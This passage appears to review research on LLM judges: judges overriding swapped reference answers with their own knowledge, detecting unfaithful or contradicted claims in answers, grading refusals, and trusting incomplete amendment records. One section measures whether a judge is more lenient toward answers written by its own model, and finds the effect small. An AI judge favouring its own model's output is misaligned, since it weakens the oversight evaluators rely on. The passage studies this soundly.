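The errors affect the systems under test differently. A benchmark might give each system a deliberately counterfactual passage and take its reference answers from that passage. GPT-4o's error would then hurt a system that answers from the passage as instructed, because the judge would fail most of its answers. Qwen-3-4B-think's error would benefit a system that ignores the passage and answers from memory. Since this judge would also pass the system that followed the passage, the evaluator could hardly tell the two systems apart.

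A judge that fails answers matching a false reference and passes true answers contradicting it can score the careless system higher. On the SciQ items, Qwen-2.5-72B passed 47.1% of the answers that matched the false reference and 76.9% of the true answers that contradicted it. This happens whenever a judge's accuracy with swapped references is below 50%. With random swaps on SciQ, six of the thirteen judges fell below that level, including Llama-3.3-70B and, narrowly, GPT-4o.

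Some wrong passes come from a judge's leniency rather than its knowledge. On SciQ with plausible swaps, Qwen-2.5-72B passed 59% of the true answers that contradicted a false reference. It also passed 31% of the false answers that contradicted a true reference, even though its knowledge should have helped it to fail them. Leniency could therefore explain perhaps half of the first figure. With random swaps the rates were 77% and 15%, so leniency explains much less of the error there.

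### Is the judge's knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the judges' parametric knowledge. Their most direct evidence is the judge's-belief swap, in which the false reference is the judge's own answer. With this swap, the gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open. They infer that judges can follow the grading instructions but make errors when the reference contradicts their parametric knowledge.

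The result shows that a substituted reference alone isn't enough to confuse a judge, but it is weaker evidence about belief than it looks. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's own answer and the swapped one agrees with it. A judge that always sided with its belief would therefore be much more accurate after the swap. Accuracy was about the same, which means the judges followed many references that contradicted their own answers.

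Weak beliefs could explain this. The questions were chosen because the judge's own answer differed from the benchmark's, so the judge may often have been guessing. Some of the disagreements are also slight, which gives the judge little reason to reject the reference answer. In the published example, the question asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The reference answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

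The popularity swaps fit this reading. On NQ-Open and PopQA, the gap was larger for every judge when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. One false reference names Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, and another names Jeong Ji-u as the father of the politician Ramkarpal Singh. A model has enough information about Dwayne Johnson's career to confidently reject the first claim, but it probably has too little about Jeong Ji-u to do the same with the second.

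Stable facts also produced larger gaps than changing ones. FreshQA labels each question by how fast its answer changes (never, slowly or fast), and the gap was low for the fast-changing questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges hold weaker beliefs about such facts and so follow the reference more readily. If so, the fault is mildest on the questions whose answers are most likely to have changed since the judge's training. It may be worse for facts that seem settled and then change, such as a legal deadline that is amended after decades.

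The differences between datasets also suggest, with one exception, that the judge overrides the reference most where it knows the subject best. GPT-4o's own answers differed from the reference on 96 of 1,000 SciQ questions, 327 of 1,000 on NQ-Open and 355 of 1,000 on PopQA. Its gaps with random swaps fall in the same order, at 48.7, 37.3 and 27.1 points. The exception is FreshQA, where GPT-4o disagreed with 200 of 452 references, a larger share than on PopQA, but had a larger gap, at 32.8 points. Lee and colleagues give a further reason for PopQA's small gaps, which is that most of its questions begin with "who", so a reference that swaps one person for another still fits the question.

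These results are good evidence that confident knowledge makes a judge more likely to set a reference aside. The evidence is mostly correlational, because a mismatch involving a famous name is also more conspicuous, and a science question is more likely to become nonsense when its answer changes.

### What instructions can fix

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt to get the judge to follow the reference, all with GPT-4o. The "direct" prompt warns the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and forbids it from using outside knowledge to override the reference. The "examples" prompt shows the judge worked cases with swapped references, including one that gives Joyce John II as the correct answer to the goalkeeper question. The "step by step" prompt has the judge write out its reasoning before the grade, and the last variant takes a majority vote over several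 such attempts. The table gives the accuracy gap in points under each prompt.

| Swap and dataset | Standard | Direct | Examples | Step by step | Step by step with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, NQ-Open | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| Random, SciQ | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Random, PopQA | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Random, FreshQA | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
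| Plausible, NQ-Open | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Plausible, SciQ | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| Plausible, PopQA | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Plausible, FreshQA | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction removed about a third of the gap with random swaps, but very little of it with plausible ones. It takes only a few sentences, so there is no reason to leave it out, but evaluators can't assume that a judge will follow it. Worked examples made results slightly worse with every plausible swap, even though they showed the judge exactly what to do.

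With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on every dataset, to about 2 points on PopQA and FreshQA. With random swaps, it increased the gap by more than 17 points on SciQ and by 2 or 3 on NQ-Open and FreshQA. Lee and colleagues summarise that reasoning helps with mild conflicts and harms with severe ones, but on PopQA it also reduced the gap with random swaps, from 27.1 to 15.7.

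To see why reasoning could do harm, the researchers read 50 cases with random swaps in which GPT-4o had graded correctly under the standard prompt and wrongly once it reasoned. In all 50, GPT-4o's written reasoning used knowledge that contradicted the reference. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The true answer is Shere Khan, but the swapped reference and the candidate answer are both Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the incorrect name, and that the answer should have been Shere Khan, and then it failed the candidate.

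In the trace, GPT-4o correctly identified that the candidate and the reference agreed but still marked the answer wrong, which rules out a failure of comparison. The 50 cases can't show how often this happens because Lee and colleagues selected them for having gone wrong. A model's written reasoning is also not always an accurate account of how it reached its verdict.

GPT-4o's gap persisted with another widely used grading prompt, so the wording of the standard prompt doesn't explain it. The gap was a little smaller on NQ-Open with random swaps (34.0 points) but much larger on SciQ (74.3). The experiments did not combine the step-by-step prompt with the direct instruction to disregard outside knowledge. They also don't show whether these prompts would help or harm any judge other than GPT-4o.

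### Do more capable judges have the same fault?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists as models grow and reflects a fundamental limitation of current LLM judges. Their results support the first claim if growth means more parameters. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen-2.5-7B (30.4 points versus 23.7), and Qwen-3-30B had a larger gap than Qwen-3-4B (28.9 versus 23.7). They suggest that a bigger model may have more knowledge that conflicts with the reference.

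The second claim is hard to square with the same results. These are the gaps with random swaps, in points:

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
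| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

GPT-5 had almost no gap on any of the four datasets, and with plausible swaps its gap never exceeded 1.3 points. The Qwen pairs are more informative because each compares two versions of a model of the same size, one of them trained to reason at length before answering. In the 30B pair, the reasoning version's gap was between a seventh and about a quarter of the other version's. In the 4B pair, the improvement was smaller, and on SciQ there was almost none. Because the gap can shrink this much between versions of one model, it looks more like something training can change than a fundamental limitation.

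Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it more likely to override a randomly swapped reference answer on three datasets, but models trained to reason overrode such swaps less often. The experiments don't explain the difference. The reasoning models may be better at following instructions in general, or their longer deliberation may give them more chances to return to the grading rule after noticing that the reference is false.

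When the reasoning judges still err, they mostly pass true answers that contradict the false reference. On NQ-Open with random swaps, GPT-5 failed 1.3% of the answers that matched the false reference but passed 7.4% of the true answers that contradicted it. For Qwen-3-30B-think, the figures were 1.8% and 16.4%. An evaluator who replaces GPT-4o with a reasoning judge should therefore expect few wrongly failed answers on conflict items, but should check for wrongly passed ones. Qwen-3-4B-think graded 42% of the randomly swapped SciQ items wrongly, so not every reasoning model is a safe choice.

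### Are random swaps a fair test?

A judge whose reference answer names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy has good reason to suspect that the reference is wrong. A human grader would probably question it, but the SimpleQA prompt allows only three grades and no way to report a suspect reference. Failing the answer could then be a sensible response to a faulty question, and the large gaps would be weak evidence of how judges treat realistic references.

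Lee and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the artificial swaps are needed to create a controlled conflict, and that a judge's job is to follow the grading instructions whether or not the reference seems believable. On this view, a judge that departs from an absurd reference has failed at its task.

The reply is right about how the task is defined, but it doesn't establish how often judges depart from the references in real benchmarks. Wrong references in practice are usually out of date or nearly correct, and plausible swaps resemble these errors more closely. The gaps are much smaller with plausible swaps. On NQ-Open, PopQA and FreshQA, eleven of the thirteen judges had gaps below 6 points, all but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On SciQ, the gaps were still 9 to 22 points for every judge except GPT-5 and Qwen-3-30B-think.

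The plausible swaps, too, were kept only if all thirteen judges rejected them. The judges therefore disbelieved both "Jens Lehmann" and "Joyce John II", but mostly accepted "Jens Lehmann" as a reference. Most judges don't abandon a reference merely because they disbelieve it. They abandon it much more often when it is absurd or contradicts something as settled as school science.

Random swaps are still useful because real answer keys occasionally contain absurd entries. If the answers in a spreadsheet shift by one row, every question gets another question's answer. A judge that silently followed the shifted key would hide an error the evaluator would want to know about. It is better to let the judge flag the reference separately while still grading against it.

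Hand-checked verdicts from ordinary use suggest that judges rarely override references that nobody has tampered with. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was grading a small model's answers against a single reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and it was meant to ask who played the girl in the 2003 film. The graded answer explained that the boy and the girl in the story have no names. The judge relied on its own knowledge and passed the answer, even though it didn't match the reference. The override was arguably reasonable, because the answer was correct under a more obvious reading of the question. With one error in 30, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%, and probably few of the 30 were conflict items.

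### Later tests with false references

Three more studies from 2026 gave judges false or mismatched references. Two of them found the opposite tendency, with judges following a false reference too readily.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used newer judges (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro). The judges marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks, with no solution, the official solution or a false one. The study compared their marks with those of three human markers who had the official answers. The false solutions moved the judges' marks away from the human ones but didn't change how the answers ranked. This can happen because a shift that affects all marks alike doesn't change rank correlation.

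Yeadon and colleagues wanted to know whether judges would check the physics for themselves, so they counted deferring to a false solution as a failure, whereas Lee and colleagues would have counted it as a success in the swapped-reference test. Allowing for this difference, the results agree with GPT-5's in that recent models mostly grade by what the evaluator supplies, even in a subject they know well. The comparison is loose, however, because a worked solution gives a judge much more to follow than a one-word reference.

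Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on material about which they could have no stored belief in *Judges Follow the Reference*. The judges checked the values that an AI agent put into its calls to other software, such as the ID of a car it was looking up for a customer. A separate model read the full history of the task and wrote what each value should be, and the judge received this text as a reference. Ma and colleagues then replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left everything else unchanged.

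On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, all four judges followed the swapped reference. Their acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and that of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. The swap even reversed verdicts that the judges had got right without any reference. Before the swap, each judge scored a correct value above a wrong one at least 92% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 43% to 78% of the time, where 50% is chance.

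The result was different on a third benchmark, where a mechanical rule generated the wrong values. Without a reference, the judges had accepted at most 11% of these values, and when the reference gave them as correct, acceptance rose by no more than 20 points. But acceptance of the correct value fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges. A false reference could thus lead a judge to reject the right value without leading it to accept the wrong one. This resembles the contrast between plausible and random swaps, because the judges were again more resistant to a reference when it gave an answer they would have rejected anyway.

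Ma and colleagues also tested whether the largest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored better when it reasoned first. Reasoning improved its scores by about 5 points when it had no reference and lowered them by about 1 point when it had one. These references had not been tampered with, so reasoning added nothing once the judge was told what the value should be. None of the four judges was a leading commercial model, so these results don't extend directly to the judges that Yeadon and colleagues used.

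The remaining study is harder to interpret. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 whether a reference supported an answer fully, partially or not at all, then replaced the reference with one from another example. Between 34% and 50% of the verdicts changed on 50 items from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, but at most 5% changed on 40 items from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions.

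Half of the TruthfulQA answers were word-for-word copies of the true reference. If the replacement reference came from an unrelated question, it no longer supported those answers, and a judge that relied on it should have changed about half of its verdicts. The judges may have been passing true answers from memory, the same error Qwen-3-4B-think made, but memory alone wouldn't explain why accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to between 55% and 75% when Zhang removed the reference altogether. The samples are small, and an irrelevant reference differs from a false one, so the result is best treated as a reason for a larger test.

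### Running the test on another judge

These studies cover a few dozen models at most, and results for one version of a model don't carry over to the next, as the Qwen pairs show. Evaluators therefore have to test the same judge and prompt they will use for grading. The test takes little work because it needs no new human answers.

The questions should come from the benchmark and be limited to those the judge answers correctly without a reference. Lee and colleagues made sure that their judges disbelieved the swapped answer, but did not make sure that they knew the true one. A judge that doesn't know the true answer has little reason to reject the swapped one, so including such questions overstates how readily it follows the reference. Plausible swaps are better for estimating ordinary behaviour, and real changes, such as a statute's old and new deadlines, are better still where the evaluator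 has them.

With 200 questions, the four pairings require 800 verdicts. If the judge passes 90% of the answers that match a false reference, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. That is small enough to distinguish a judge like GPT-5 from one like GPT-4o, but too large to choose between two good judges. The evaluator should record the two error rates separately and compare each with the same judge's rate under true references, to avoid mistaking general leniency or strictness for an effect of belief.

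## Testing whether a judge detects departures from a source passage

A judge that grades against a reference answer compares two short texts. Checking a long answer against source passages takes more steps. The judge has to pick out the claims in the answer, find the parts of the passages that bear on each one, and decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. It then has to combine these findings into a verdict on the whole answer.

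The rule for that last step affects the scores. When they check claims one by one, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, count a summary as unfaithful if any of its claims departs from the source. Suppose a judge using such a rule wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. It will fail about a third of fully supported answers that make 20 claims, but only 4% of those that make two. It would then penalise systems that write longer answers, even if their claims are just as reliable. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use a more lenient rule, in which an unsupported side claim makes an answer "partially supported" and only an unsupported main conclusion makes it "unsupported".

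Refusals need a separate rule because a reply such as "The passages do not answer this question" makes no claim about the subject. A judge that only checks claims about the subject will find nothing wrong with the reply, even when the passages contain the answer. Usually, a refusal is counted as right if the passages lack the answer and wrong if they contain it, so the judge has to search the passages for the answer.

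Grading support is harder for LLM judges than recognising a refusal. Franzone and colleagues had four LLM judges label 2,400 answers to legal questions. The judges' kappa was 0.998 on whether an answer attempted the question or declined it, but only 0.379 on how well the passages supported the 1,139 attempts. The judges gave the same support label 84.3% of the time, but most attempts were fully supported, so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement.

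### Summaries with true and false additions

A judge that scores by the evidence has to detect additions even when they are true. Qi and colleagues built FHSumBench, a set of 1,336 news summaries, to test this. They started from summaries that annotators had marked as correct and inserted a short description after a name. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, the true insertion is "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one is "a city in America". The article contains neither. The set has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with none.

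The judge answers yes or no to whether each summary is faithful to the article and whether it is factual according to common knowledge. A summary that adds a true statement that isn't in the article is unfaithful but factual, and the judge has to get both answers right.

Qi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many summaries of each kind the judge finds with how often it is right when it names that kind. GPT-4o scored 0.46, or 0.50 with the best of several retrieval methods, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. These figures make GPT-4o look closer to guessing than it was. Its accuracies on the three kinds of summary average 62%, but the published average is 46.5%, which is their sum divided by four, while the figure for guessing is a sum divided by three. GPT-4o's sum was probably divided by four because two yes-or-no answers allow a fourth verdict, faithful but false, which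 is wrong for every summary in the set.

The accuracies for each kind of summary are more informative (the averages here divide by three):

| How GPT-4o judged | True addition | False addition | No addition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% | 62.0% |
| Reasoning step by step | 21.8% | 94.4% | 73.4% | 63.2% |
| With background facts added to the article | 25.0% | 97.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% |
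| Retrieving from article and background facts together | 47.7% | 82.9% | 47.8% | 59.5% |
| Retrieving from the article, then from background facts | 43.9% | 82.9% | 65.4% | 64.1% |

GPT-4o classified nearly all the false additions correctly but fewer than half of the true ones. Both kinds of addition have the same form and neither appears in the article, so the gap in accuracy is good evidence that the judge's knowledge affects its verdict. The effect is probably smaller than this gap suggests, because Qi and colleagues picked the false descriptions at random from unrelated descriptions, and many must have been obviously wrong.

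Some of the errors on true additions would also not matter to an evaluator who scores only faithfulness. For example, the summary of an article about a health study in Scotland adds that Scotland is a "home nation of the United Kingdom". Judging directly, GPT-4o correctly marked the summary as unfaithful but wrongly marked it as untrue.

When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4o called the same phrase "factual but irrelevant" and passed the summary as faithful. Qi and colleagues read 30 of the errors that GPT-4o made while reasoning. In 19 of them, it found no departure from the article because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the inserted description was faithful. In nine, it called the addition false for lack of evidence. In the other two, its reasoning was flawed, for example because the verdict contradicted the reasoning before it. GPT-4o also relied on its own knowledge in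 Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference test, but there this led it to fail answers that it should have passed.

Reasoning also made GPT-4o more lenient overall, raising the share of clean summaries it passed from 51% to 73%. Most of the methods in the table similarly reduce one kind of error but increase another, and the best average is only two points above the direct method's. GPT-4o may have been right to fail some of the clean summaries. Qi and colleagues prepared part of the set by deleting phrases that annotators had marked as false, which could have left in true details that the original summary had added to the source.

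Putting background facts next to the article lowered accuracy on true additions from 40.5% to 25.0%, probably because the additions then matched something in the prompt and so looked supported. Evaluators who give a judge background facts should therefore keep them separate from the source. The background in this experiment was also not independent of the judge. Wikidata, a public database of facts, covered only 35.9% of the names, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the descriptions.

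Larger models were not better at classifying true additions. When judging directly, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 classified 40.9% of them correctly, compared with 18.4% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Two-stage retrieval raised the larger model's accuracy to 48.1%. These models and GPT-4o date from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

### Answers that contradict the passages

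Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested newer judges on answers that contradict the source. They used questions from GaRAGe, a dataset that pairs questions with passages and human-written answers. One question asks how Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, influenced attendance in 2024. According to the passages, attendance rose by 48%. The test has four steps:

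1. A model chooses one claim on which the answer depends and changes it in every passage that states or implies it. Here 48% becomes 35%.
2. Another model and a program check that the change would alter the answer, that the passages still agree with each other, and that no trace of the original claim remains. Of 300 questions, 275 passed every check.
3. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answer the question from the altered passages. GPT-5.4 answered that attendance rose by 35%.
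4. The same three models judge every answer against the original passages, without being told of the change. They should flag the 35%.

The systems didn't always repeat the altered claim. Some answered from memory, some refused, and a few reported that the passages were inconsistent. GPT-5.4, this time with access to the alterations, sorted the answers by how the system had responded.

| What the answer did | Verdicts | Flagged as containing an error |
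|---|---|---|
| Gave the altered claim | 1,212 | 84.6% |
| Gave both the altered and the original claim | 132 | 66.7% |
| Gave the original claim, from memory | 42 | 0% |
| Refused or called the evidence insufficient | 376 | 34.6% |
| Reported a conflict between passages | 51 | 90.2% |
| Did not address the claim | 606 | 4.1% |

(The counts for refusals and reported conflicts leave out a few answers that also stated the altered claim.)

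The judges caught about five in six of the answers that simply followed the altered text. When a judge flagged an answer, it cited one of the altered passages at least 94% of the time.

Selvam and Ghosh mainly wanted to know whether a judge is lenient towards answers that the same model wrote. Comparing its verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other systems' answers wouldn't settle this, because the answers differ. Grok, for instance, refused 24.7% of the time and GPT only 5.4%. They therefore compared the three judges on the same answer:

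Δ_a = Y_{g,a} − ½ Σ_{j≠g} Y_{j,a}

Here, a is an answer written by model g, and Y_{j,a} is 1 if judge j flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If GPT had missed the 35% in its own answer while Grok and Gemini flagged it, Δ would be −1. Averaged over the answers that gave an altered claim, Δ was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). The judges weren't noticeably more lenient towards contradictions in their own model's answers, though a leniency of one or two points would fit the data.

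The averages for single models look less reassuring than the overall average, at −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, but they mix each judge's leniency towards its own answers with its general strictness. Gemini flagged more of the altered claims than GPT or Grok did, whichever system had written the answer. These differences in strictness largely cancel in the overall average because the three systems wrote similar numbers of these answers.

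### When the label and the judge's task differ

The judges flagged a third of the refusals and nine-tenths of the answers that reported a conflict, although none of these answers gave the altered claim. The experiment's automatic label records only whether an answer adopted that claim, so all these flags count as false alarms. But Selvam and Ghosh had asked the judges to flag *any* factual error against the passages, so a flag could be correct if the answer contained some other error.

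A human reviewer checked 88 verdicts, including 25 of the apparent false alarms. In 22 of the 25, the answer contained another real error. In two, the label was wrong, and one case was unclear, so the reviewer confirmed no false alarms. One answer avoided the altered claim, which was about enforcement work by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. But it said that recent SEC changes had moved leases onto company balance sheets, and the passages attributed the lease rule to a different body, so Grok was right to flag the answer.

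The audit was small, and one person carried it out. It found no false alarms in 25 cases, but the true share could still be as high as 12%. Even so, the audit is enough to show that the automatic label is a poor measure of false alarms here. An evaluator who trusted the label might have rejected a judge for finding errors that nobody had planted.

The mismatch also complicates the finding on leniency. When answers avoided the altered claim, judges flagged those from their own model 4.3 points less often than the other two judges did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to the mismatch and don't regard it as evidence of leniency, but their audit doesn't settle the matter. If the other judges' flags were mostly right, judges missed real errors in their own model's answers. But the reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers that had avoided the altered claim.

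The systems and the judges also read different passages. For a question about National Dog Month and pet adoption, an altered claim said that the event discouraged adoption. One system replied that some passages had the event promoting adoption and others had it discouraging adoption. This accurately described what the system had read, but not the original passages that the judge saw, which contained no such conflict. A judge given only the original passages therefore penalises systems for noticing bad evidence. If the aim is to score faithfulness, the judge should receive the same passages as the system.

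### What a test with true passages cannot show

The judges in this experiment checked answers against the original passages, which were mostly true. The evidence and the judges' knowledge therefore mostly agreed. A judge that remembered the 48% rise could flag "35%" without reading anything. The answers from memory are no better as a test, because they agreed with the passages as well as with what the models knew. A judge that ignored the passages would have passed them too. (The 42 verdicts also cover only 14 answers.)

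The recall of 84.6% therefore can't show whether a judge follows a passage that conflicts with its memory. The gap in the swapped-reference test measures this for short answers. The accurate citations suggest that the judges read the passages, but a judge could also identify a possible error from memory and then find the passage that confirms it.

The altered passages already exist, so a stronger test would need only new verdicts:

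| Passages given to the judge | Answer says 35% | Answer says 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Original (48%) | Flag | Pass |
| Altered (35%) | Pass | Flag |

Selvam and Ghosh tested the case in the first row. In the second row, a judge that relies on the passage and a judge that relies on its memory give opposite verdicts. FHSumBench comes closer to this conflict, because an added fact is true and matches the judge's memory, and the judge has to detect that the article doesn't contain it. But an article that leaves a fact out doesn't contradict it, so FHSumBench doesn't test the second row either.

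### Choosing between two answers

A judge that has to choose between two answers needs an order of priority, because one may be more faithful to the passages and the other more complete. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, set out such an order in ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers:

1. *Refusal.* If one answer refuses and the other doesn't, the refusal wins only if the passages lack the information.
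2. *Faithfulness.* If both attempt the question, the more faithful answer wins.
3. *Completeness.* If they are equally faithful, the more complete answer wins.
4. *Conciseness.* If they are also equally complete, the more concise answer wins.

Each pair tests one of these steps. In one faithfulness pair, the question is who has the first pick in this year's basketball draft, and the passages concern the 2015 draft. Both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. One adds that the Los Angeles Lakers have the first pick in 2018, which the passages don't support, so the judge should prefer the other answer.

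Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, Xu and colleagues ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer both times, so random choice would score 25%. The table gives results for refusals and faithfulness, and the overall score across all criteria.

| Judge | Rejects a needless refusal | Prefers a justified refusal | Faithfulness, question answering | Faithfulness, summaries | Overall |
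|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 59.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 50.8% | 45.8% |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8% | 22.0% | 40.4% | 38.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 43.2% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 29.7% |

OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score, 55.3%. It did worst on conciseness, with 15.3% on question answering and 27.0% on summaries. It averaged 72% over the four columns on refusals and faithfulness, and that average is a better guide than the overall score for an evaluator who wants to detect departures from a source.

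Faithfulness was harder to judge in summaries than in answers to questions. The source texts for summaries were about four times as long. Many of the unfaithful answers also came from a model that Xu and colleagues told to be unfaithful, while the summaries were ordinary model outputs that people annotated. The lower figures for summaries are therefore probably closer to what a judge would achieve in practice.

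Justified refusals were a weak point even for o1. Training a model as a judge could make this worse. SFRJudge-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to evaluate answers. The training raised its score on needless refusals from 28.0% to 70.8% but lowered its score on justified ones from 43.2% to 22.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few good refusals. A judge with this fault favors a system that guesses over one that reports that the passages don't contain the answer.

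A test of a judge has to include both justified and needless refusals. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to decide only by whether refusing was right, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.6% on justified refusals and 0% on needless ones. It chose the refusal almost every time, so it would have looked excellent on a test with only unanswerable questions. The same instruction hardly changed o1's scores (94.8% on needless refusals and 47.2% on justified ones).

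MiniCheck-7B, a model built only to detect unsupported statements, has the opposite bias. It scored 93.6% on needless refusals but 20.4% on justified ones. Random choice would score 50%, because the model rates each answer separately.

### Newer results on the same benchmark

Later work suggests that training can correct the fault with refusals. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which give each answer a single number and which developers mostly use to train other models. The 4,000 training pairs rewarded answers that kept to the retrieved documents and refusals where the documents fell short. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, scored 75.2% overall and 81.6% on justified refusals.

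Those scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because random choice scores 50% when a model rates each answer separately. A fairer comparison is with o1's accuracy in the better of its two runs, which was 66.2% overall and 54.0% on justified refusals. Coman and colleagues also trained the 24-billion-parameter model on the same pairs without the documents, and it scored only 56.9% overall. The version trained with the documents had therefore learned to compare answers with them, rather than relying only on the style of a good answer.

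Franzone and colleagues tested mostly small open models on 373 of the pairs. Before training, the general-purpose models scored between 54% and 62%, where chance is again 50%. As each model's choice, they took the answer to which it assigned the higher total probability, a method that favours short answers. Because they didn't ask the models for a verdict, the scores are little evidence of how the models would do as ordinary judges.

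Training raised the score of one of these models, Ministral-8B, from 56.8% to 72.7%, and its score on justified refusals from 30% to 78%. Its score on the faithfulness of summaries stayed at 56.8%. Most of the training pairs came from ContextualJudgeBench itself, so the model may have improved partly by learning the wording of the benchmark's refusals.

Neither study tested a leading commercial model newer than o1, so it is unclear whether current judges still undervalue justified refusals. An evaluator can check by removing the passage that contains the answer from half of the test questions. The replacement passages should be on a related topic, because a judge may find it harder to recognise that an answer is missing when the passages come close to giving it. Franzone and colleagues found this effect in models answering legal questions, which refused correctly 95% of the time when the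 remaining passages were random, but only about 74% of the time when a search had picked passages close to the question.

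## Testing whether a judge trusts faulty evidence too much

A judge can also fail by accepting supplied evidence that is wrong or incomplete when it could have noticed the problem. For example, if the evaluator wants to know whether an answer is true and gives the judge both the source documents and a record about them, the judge should notice when the record leaves out something in the documents. Accepting faulty evidence is not a failure if the judge was told to grade by an answer key.

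In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) test whether judges trust faulty evidence too much, using documents that are no longer in force. An answer can quote a contract, regulation or technical standard exactly and still be wrong because a newer document had replaced it by the date in question. Developers often give the judge an amendment record, which lists which document replaced which and when. These records are rarely complete, and if nobody entered a replacement, a lookup returns the old document as still in force.

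### A record with missing links

Shah and colleagues took 48 cases in which one document replaced another from the index of Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. For example, RFC 6312, on running the IPv6 protocol in mobile networks, appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The publisher maintains the index, so nobody had to label the right verdicts by hand.

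Each test item asks which document specifies a subject as of a certain date, and supplies an answer that cites one document. There are four kinds:

| Item | The answer cites | Date in the question | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document | After the replacement | Flag as replaced |
| Control | The new document | After the replacement | Pass |
| Date control | The old document | Before the replacement | Pass |
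| Decoy | An old document that a newer one updated but did not replace | After the update | Pass |

The date control exposes a judge that objects to every old citation, and the decoy exposes one that objects whenever a newer document on the subject exists. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the leading models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Its high catch rate came mostly from disliking old documents. (Two worked examples in the prompt cut those false alarms to five.)

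The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that states the replacement or names the other document. In most conditions it also sees one line from the amendment record that gives the cited document's status. Shah and colleagues then randomly deleted half the links from the record. For the 24 faults that depended on a deleted link, which they call gap faults, the line now gave the status "in force".

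A fault counts as caught only if the judge's stated reason is that a later document had replaced the cited one. Counting every objection would have changed the results. Given both texts and no record, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised some objection to 22 of the 48 controls, but never objected that the document was out of date. In the pilot, when it saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for 11.

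### With a correct record

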